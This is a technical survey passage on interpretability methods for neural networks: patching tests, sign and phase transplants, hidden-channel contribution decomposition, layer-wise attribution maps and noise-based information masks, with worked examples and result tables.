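However, distance alone is a poor warning sign. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in networks, so they knew which interventions relied on them. In a small classifier with ten classes, the distance to the nearest natural state hardly distinguished successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway from those that didn't (an AUROC of 0.586). Their own test had an AUROC of 0.937. It limits each later unit to its range in natural runs with the same output and measures how much of the margin disappears.

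In language models, this test also worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their natural range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unnatural. In two families of unmodified language models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on units outside their natural range. In a third model, the figure was about 30 per cent for one search method on one task.

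### Transplanting signs and phases

*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) used patching to test which component of a layer state determines the class. The method adapts a 1981 experiment by Oppenheim and Lim. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). When Oppenheim and Lim combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another, the result looked like the image that supplied the phases.

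Yıldırım made the same swap inside trained networks. For images A and B of different classes, the hybrid state is

h̃ = |h_A| · φ(h_B)

where φ is the phase. For a complex number, φ is its direction, and for a real number it is simply the sign. If A's state is (3, −1, 2) and B's is (−0.5, 4, 1), the hybrid is (−3, 1, 2). The network finishes the forward pass from the hybrid, and the experiment records whether it predicts A's class, B's class or another.

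The test used four networks and 2,488 pairs of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. PRISM2D, which computes with complex numbers, and GFNet-Ti, which filters its states with Fourier transforms, were trained from scratch on those classes. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 used public ImageNet weights. The table shows how often the prediction matched the image that supplied the phase or sign.

| Network | Component copied | Depth at which predictions follow the donor | Last block | Accuracy without intervention |
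|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Sign | From the first block, increasing with depth | 91% | About 93% |
| ResNet-50 | Sign before the block's final ReLU | Only in the last few blocks | 88% | About 93% |
| PRISM2D | Complex phase | By layer 2 | 76% | About 78% |
| GFNet-Ti | Sign | Increasing through the early and middle layers | 75% | About 78% |

The networks misclassify some donor images even without an intervention, so the last column is roughly the highest rate one can expect. Copying the signs or phases in the last block had almost the same effect as supplying the whole donor image. The same swap on raw pixels moved only about 14 per cent of predictions.

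In the controls, the deep-layer magnitudes of different images had a correlation of only about 0.6, so the hybrid was not just a copy of B's state. Replacing each image's magnitudes with the average over a batch left accuracy close to normal in every network except ResNet-50, while random phases reduced it to about 2 per cent.

In another control, Yıldırım kept A's magnitudes and took the phases from a third image, C. In layer 9 of PRISM2D, 84.3 per cent of predictions matched C and 2.7 per cent matched B. In GFNet-Ti, 74.5 per cent matched C, but 12.0 per cent matched B. The 12.0 per cent is puzzling, because the hybrid contained nothing from B and only 1 per cent would match by chance.

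The controls do not rule out a purely geometric explanation. If both states were independent random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero, the hybrid would have a cosine of about 2/π, or 0.64, with B and about 0 with A. A linear head would therefore tend to treat the hybrid as B even if training had given signs no special role. In the trained networks, the cosine with B was 0.7 to 0.8. Yıldırım proposes a stricter control that would hold this cosine fixed, but leaves it for future work. The swap also changes a whole layer at once, so it does not identify the visual features behind the decision.

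### Why ResNet-50 first seemed to be an exception

Swapping signs at the points between ResNet-50's blocks had almost no effect. Each block ends with a ReLU, so there are no negative signs to copy there. Yıldırım therefore moved the swap to just before that ReLU. Suppose A's values there are (3, −1) and B's are (−0.5, 4). The hybrid, with A's magnitudes and B's signs, is (−3, 1). The ReLU turns this into (0, 1), so the same unit is active as for B. After the ReLU, the pattern of zeros holds the information that was in the signs. This probably explains why replacing the magnitudes after the ReLU with batch averages reduced ResNet-50's accuracy almost to chance.

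In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on signs in smaller networks. Flipping 20 per cent of the signs in every layer reduced accuracy to about chance. When they replaced every magnitude with a random number but restored the original signs at every layer, an 18-layer ResNet remained 93 to 95 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. Restoring the signs at every layer biases this comparison in their favour. Even with their signs restored, fully connected ReLU networks lost about 36 percentage points of accuracy.

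The ResNet-50 result also concerns where the class information is located. Before the final classifier, global average pooling replaces each channel with its average over all positions. This average corresponds to one term of the channel's Fourier transform, and the other terms describe how the activation varies across the image. Yıldırım swapped the average term and the other terms separately.

In the early blocks, swapping only the channel averages did not transfer the class. Copying the Fourier phases, which mainly describe spatial arrangement, transferred it in about 70 per cent of cases near block 2, but less often in deeper blocks. In the last few blocks, the averages had more influence than the phases, and swapping them just before pooling produced the donor's class 93 per cent of the time. Class information therefore moves from the spatial arrangement of activations into the channel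 averages.

The 93 per cent follows from the architecture, because pooling keeps only each channel's average. Suppose a channel has the values (4, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B. Shifting A's values to match B's average gives (3, −1), and pooling then returns 1, as it does for B. The informative finding is that the same swap has no effect in earlier blocks.

### Contributions of hidden channels

Transplanting a whole state does not show which channels matter. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues measure this in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) by extending integrated gradients to hidden units. At each step from the baseline to the image, they multiply the change in a unit's activation by the slope of the top logit with respect to that unit:

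contribution of unit j = ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂hⱼ) · (dhⱼ/dα) dα

In practice they use ten steps and sum each channel's contributions over all positions. If the whole signal passes through the layer, the contributions of all its channels add up to the change in the logit. This does not hold for an attention layer whose skip connection carries part of the signal around it.

Unlike its activation, a unit's contribution depends on what later layers do with it. Suppose the logit is S = 2h₁ − h₃, with activations h₁ = 1, h₂ = 5 and h₃ = 3. Relative to a baseline where all three are zero, the contributions are 2, 0 and −3. The most active unit, h₂, contributes nothing, and h₃ lowers the logit.

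Melander and colleagues computed contributions for 50,000 ImageNet photographs in ResNet-50. In every layer, fewer channels had large contributions than had large activations, and the contributions became more concentrated with depth. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the logit at some positions also tended to strongly lower it at others. This link weakened in later layers, where more channels mainly raised or mainly lowered the logit. The contributions also varied in more independent directions in deeper layers. They were about equally concentrated when the target was the difference between the top two predictions rather than the top one alone.

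They then trained an autoencoder to find "modes", groups of channels that tend to contribute together. Although the autoencoder never received class labels, many modes corresponded closely to a class. To test a mode, they either removed its most important channels or kept only those. For "black widow", removing 2 per cent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected others. Across classes, this method needed fewer channels than selecting them by activation. Because other classes were largely unaffected, the drop in accuracy is unlikely to be general damage from putting the network in an unnatural state.

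The test that keeps only a mode's channels is weaker evidence. The altered network still recognised the target class and failed on the others, but a network that answered "black widow" for every picture would get the same result.

In a ViT-B, modes based on activations matched the classes more closely than modes based on contributions, but removing the activation modes was less effective. In the deeper half of the network, removing them from the tokens harmed other classes more than the target class. Melander and colleagues suggest that the most active token features there may count against the class they represent.

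## How attribution maps differ from layer to layer

Melander and colleagues summed each hidden channel's contributions over all positions. Summing over all channels at each position instead gives an attribution map of the layer. Researchers can compute such a map at any depth by splitting the network into a lower part, which turns the image into a layer state, and an upper part, which turns that state into the logit. They can then apply any map method to the upper part, using activations in place of pixel values. Maps from different layers can show the evidence in different places, even when each accounts for the whole logit.

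### Splitting the logit at any layer

Let hₖ be the activations of the last hidden layer, wₖ their weights for one class and b the bias of that class:

S = Σₖ wₖhₖ + b

Each hₖ depends on the activations gⱼ of the layer below, through weights vₖⱼ and a bias cₖ:

hₖ = ReLU(Σⱼ vₖⱼgⱼ + cₖ)

For a given image, each ReLU is either on or off. A unit that is on passes its sum unchanged, and a unit that is off passes zero. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

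S = Σⱼ (Σₖ wₖvₖⱼ) · gⱼ + Σₖ wₖcₖ + b

where the sums over k include only the units that are on. The factor in front of gⱼ is the slope ∂S/∂gⱼ, and the factor in front of cₖ is the slope ∂S/∂cₖ. Repeating the substitution layer by layer gives the general rule for layer l:

S = Σ (activation in layer l × its slope) + Σ (bias in a later layer × its slope)

In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) states this rule for every layer, extending Srinivas and Fleuret's version for pixels. The rule holds only if the whole signal passes through layer l, as it does at the output of a block with a skip connection. The margin between two classes' logits splits in the same way, because both logits share the same pattern of active ReLUs.

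The small network used earlier to explain relevance propagation shows how the maps can differ. With two biases added, it has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, hidden units h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) = 1 and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) = 4, and the logit S = 2h₁ + h₂ − 1 = 5. Suppose x₁ and h₁ are on the left of the image, and x₂ and h₂ are on the right.

| Layer | Left | Right | Biases of later layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
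| Pixels | 7 | −2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 5 |
| Hidden layer | 2 | 4 | −1 | 5 |

Attribution is higher on the left in the pixel map and on the right in the hidden map, but both maps sum to the logit once the biases are included. The layer between them moves evidence across positions. For example, the value of 2 at h₁ is the sum of 6 from the left pixel and −4 from the right pixel.

Biases can even reverse an attribution's sign between layers. Suppose a network passes the evidence x = 1 through the unit h = ReLU(10 − x) = 9 to the logit S = 10 − h = 1. The pixel map gives x a value of 1, but the hidden map gives h a value of −9, and the output bias of 10 accounts for the difference.

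Grabska-Barwińska found such reversals in a ResNet-50. For a photograph of a gazelle, the logit was 18.3, but the activation terms summed to a negative number at many layers. Most of this network's biases come from batch normalisation, a step that rescales and shifts each channel. She gradually reduced all biases to zero while retraining the network, which kept over 99 per cent of its performance. The total at every layer then equalled the new logit, 20.2, and large regions no longer changed sign. However, removing the biases did not improve the best unsigned maps' results in pixel-removal tests, so she concluded that completeness is not essential for a useful map.

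### What a late map leaves out

A map of the hidden layer depends on the layers below only through the activations they produce. If the first hidden unit were ReLU(x₂ − x₁), it would still equal 1 for this image and the hidden map would still be (2, 4), but the pixel map would change from (7, −2) to (−1, 6). The hidden map shows how the upper part of the network turned these activations into the score, but not which pixels produced the activations.

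In many convolutional networks, the part above the last convolutional layer is very small. A ResNet averages each channel over its Z positions and then applies one linear layer:

S = Σₘ cₘ · (1/Z) Σ Aₘ(u, v) + b

Here cₘ is the class weight of channel m, and the inner sum runs over all positions. The slope is cₘ/Z at every position, so gradient times input, integrated gradients from a zero baseline and Grad-CAM (before its final ReLU) all give the same map:

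map(u, v) = Σₘ (cₘ/Z) · Aₘ(u, v)

This map explains only one averaging step and one linear layer. It doesn't explain how the network detected an object, which happens entirely in earlier layers.

### Comparing methods at the same depth

Comparisons of attribution methods often apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer but compute gradients at the input pixels, so a difference in scores may come from the layer rather than the method. Rao, Böhle and Schiele therefore applied each method at the same layers of two convolutional networks in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. Their follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), extends the comparison to seven networks.

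They arranged four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. They then computed a map for one of the four classes and scored it:

localisation = positive attribution in the photograph of that class / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25. Each method produced 2,000 maps.

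| Method | At the pixels | At layers in between | At the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Little better than a uniform map | Steadily better with depth | High, comparable to Grad-CAM |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Poor until close to the last layer | High |
| LRP with the z-plus rule | High | High | High |

The difference between Grad-CAM and the two gradient-based methods almost disappears at the last layer. In networks that end in averaging and a linear layer, the formula above guarantees much of this agreement. The VGG networks have several layers above the last convolution, so the agreement there is an empirical finding rather than a consequence of the formula.

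Much of the remaining difference between early and late maps is fine-grained noise. On VGG19, the localisation scores of integrated gradients at the pixels had a rank correlation of 0.30 with those of Grad-CAM at the last layer. When Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel maps with a filter 129 pixels wide, the correlation rose to 0.78. On a 152-layer ResNet, blurring raised it from 0.16 to 0.48. Blurring helped gradient times input much less in networks with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation scrambles the signs of the contributions and leaves part of the evidence in the biases, which the map omits.

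LRP is the exception because the z-plus rule largely preserves the signs assigned at the last layer as it passes relevance back to the input. When Rao and colleagues gave positive contributions little or no extra weight, LRP localised poorly at the pixels. Its high pixel-level score with the z-plus rule therefore reflects the last layer's localisation more than any evidence from the layers below.

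The grid score measures localisation, but a network may use features from a neighbouring photograph, for example when two of the four show dogs. Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version of the test in which each photograph has its own classifier, with no connection to the other three. They also put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. The gradient-based methods were almost perfect at every layer. Grad-CAM at the last layer highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one of them could affect the logit. This test detects attributions that must be wrong, but not how well a map ranks the pixels within the right photograph.

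### Stretching a coarse map over the image

Software enlarges a map from a late layer to the size of the image before displaying it. This assumes that each position in the layer corresponds to the same relative position in the image. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so enlargement assigns each position a square of about 16 by 16 pixels. But each position can respond to an area of 196 by 196 pixels, called its receptive field, because every convolution and pooling step widens this area. The enlarged map is still often roughly right, because pixels near the centre of the receptive field have more paths to the position and so usually have more influence.

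Averaging over positions creates a further problem. A ResNet's classifier uses only the channel averages of the final feature maps, so shuffling the positions in those maps would leave every logit unchanged. Yıldırım traced the class information in the last blocks of ResNet-50 to channel averages. The position of a highlight then matters only as a clue to which pixels caused the activation.

In a vision transformer, attention can move information any distance in a single layer. Suppose a bird's beak is in a patch on the left, and attention copies this evidence into a token on the right and from there into the class token. A map of the later layer would highlight the right side of the image. Skip connections help each token keep some information about its own patch, but the architecture does not guarantee that the decision uses that information.

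### A region the network cannot use

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a classifier for which part of the correct attribution map is known with certainty. They took a network based on VGG-16 and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last convolutional layer to later layers. The receptive fields of the top five rows end 54 pixels above the bottom edge of the image, so the bottom 24 per cent of the image cannot affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the network was 66.5 per cent accurate, compared with 71.5 per cent without the zeroed weights.

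They then made two sets of 100 images that showed one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the unusable strip. Each image in the first set joined pieces of two photographs, and the second set came from an image generator. They scored each map by taking the square root of the sum of the squared values in the strip and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole map. A uniform map would score about 49 per cent, and a correct one would score 0.

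| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

The methods that fail give each feature map a single weight for all positions. Suppose a feature map has the value 3 at the top and 3 at the bottom, and the logit is twice the top value. The slopes are then 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom. Grad-CAM averages them to get a weight of 1 and gives (3, 3). HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own slope and gives (6, 0). The same averaging explains why Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class in the grid.

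HiResCAM avoids this error but not the one caused by stretching. Its enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image. The network cannot use the bottom 24 per cent, but it can use the remaining 37 per cent that the map leaves blank.

Ordinary networks do not have a wall of zero weights, so the percentages do not apply to them. The same cause is still present, because the slope of a feature map usually varies with position when several layers follow it.

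### Combining layers

Late maps are coarse and early maps are noisy, so several methods combine them. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, propose a rule for when this is worthwhile. If a target covers a fraction ρ of the image and the layer has H by W positions, the target occupies about

n = ρ · H · W

positions. A small target can lie between the centres of neighbouring positions, so that the peak of an enlarged map misses it whatever the weights. A target two positions wide and two high always contains a centre, which suggests adding a finer layer when n is below about four. Pituitary tumours in the study's brain scans covered 1.41 per cent of the image on average. That is 0.9 positions in the deepest layer (8 by 8) and 12.7 in a finer one (30 by 30).

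The method keeps the strongest patterns in the gradients across positions and channels, so a channel's weight can vary over the image. It then averages the maps from a finer and a deeper layer. The table shows how often the peak fell on the target for this method and a related one that gives each channel a single weight.

| Images | Weights | Deepest layer only | Two layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
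| Brain tumours | One per channel | 20.5% | 18.7% |
| Brain tumours | Varying by position | 25.8% | 43.3% |
| Everyday objects | One per channel | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Everyday objects | Varying by position | 91.2% | 94.7% |

The gain was largest for small targets, as the rule predicts. With weights that varied by position, it was 21 percentage points for everyday objects covering less than 5 per cent of the image and 1 point for those covering more than 35 per cent.

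The evidence that combining layers makes the maps more faithful is weaker. On the brain scans, it hardly changed the insertion score (0.845 to 0.847) and worsened the deletion score (0.453 to 0.510). Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the worse score to the unnatural scans that the deletion test creates. The peak may also be better placed more because the finer layer responds to visible structure than because the classifier uses the tumour.

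Winsor-CAM, another method from 2026, combines Grad-CAM maps from every convolutional layer after limiting extreme values. Grabska-Barwińska had earlier tested combined maps by removing the lowest-ranked parts of the image until the decision changed, and found that including every layer is not always best. On VGG-16, the average over all hidden layers did best, and adding the pixel map made it worse. On ResNet-50, the average of the top two layers did best. Combined maps also can't be read in units of the logit, because each layer's map describes the same logit and a sum over layers counts the same evidence several times.

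### Measuring a region's information with noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, take a different approach to a hidden layer. They replace as much of its state as possible with noise while keeping the classification correct. For an activation h, the later layers receive

h̃ = λh + (1 − λ)ε

The noise ε follows a normal distribution with the unit's usual mean μ and standard deviation σ. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes. The values of λ form a mask over the layer, which the method adjusts to minimise

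loss = −log p(class) + β · (total cost of the mask)

The cost measures how far the distribution of h̃ for this image differs from pure noise. If z = (h − μ)/σ is the activation's distance from its mean, the cost in bits is

cost = −log₂(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²z² − 1] / (2 ln 2)

| λ | Cost for an average activation (z = 0) | Cost for an unusual activation (z = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
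| 0.5 | 0.46 bits | 1.18 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.61 bits | 4.94 bits |

The mask starts at λ ≈ 0.993, so almost everything passes. The method then optimises the mask for ten steps, using ten noisy copies of the image at each step. A slight blur keeps the mask smooth. Finally, the method adds up the estimated information across all channels at each position and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

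Averaged over many images, the information estimate is an upper limit on the mutual information between the original and the noisy state. It can be too high because it treats units as independent. If two neighbouring units always have the same value, the estimate for passing both is twice the estimate for passing one, although the second adds little information.

If a position receives zero bits, only noise passes there. If the network still recognises the class, it did not need the information at that position. Schulz and colleagues present this as a guarantee, but note that the network may still use the information when there is no noise. For example, the mask may keep one of the two headlights and give the other zero bits. A region can also receive zero bits because it contains evidence against the class. After optimisation, the probability of the class was usually close to 1, which suggests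 that the noise had removed such evidence. A region with zero bits can therefore still affect the margin.

The guarantee also applies only to positions in the layer, not to the pixels beneath them. Neighbouring positions have overlapping receptive fields, so information from those pixels may still pass through a neighbour. The guarantee does not cover values close to zero either, since many small values can add up.

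The map depends on β and on the layer. When β was too large, noise replaced everything, the map became uniform and the probability of the correct class fell to zero. The remaining probability therefore needs to be reported with the map. For ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues added the noise at a middle layer because a later one would have made the enlarged map blurrier. The table compares their maps with others on that network. The removal score is the area between two curves, one for removing the least important regions first and one for removing the most important first. The box score is the share of top-ranked pixels inside the object's box.

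| Method | Removal score | Box score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise mask (middle layer) | 0.571 | 0.620 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.468 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.541 | 0.465 |
| Integrated gradients (pixels) | 0.424 | 0.372 |

The noise mask was clearly better at localisation, but on removal it performed about as well as Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the weight randomisation test. The methods also work at different depths, so the choice of layer may explain part of the noise mask's advantage over integrated gradients.

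### Carrying the noise mask to the pixels

Moving the noise to an earlier layer means the map needs less stretching, but it makes the estimate of how much information passes through the noise less accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, show this for a photograph of a broom. As they moved the noise towards the first layer of VGG-16, the estimates became too high, the optimisation removed too much information, and the broom faded from the map.

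Their method reaches the pixels in three steps:

1. Find the noise mask for a deep layer, where the cost estimate is more accurate.
2. Search for a mask on the pixels that makes the noisy image produce the same distribution of states in that deep layer. A second network, trained to tell the two distributions apart, guides the search.
3. Use this pixel mask as the starting assumption about what passes, and optimise a new pixel mask that keeps the class recognisable at the lowest cost.

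The final map has one value per pixel, so it does not need to be enlarged. The method also does not require the hidden layers to preserve positions. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a recurrent network that classifies film reviews, where the original version failed to highlight the relevant words.

The pixel map still depends on what the first mask keeps at the deep layer. Suppose an image has two headlights, each sufficient for the network's decision, and the first mask keeps only one. The second step then selects pixels that reproduce that selection, so the other headlight may be missing from the final map even though the unaltered network responds to both.
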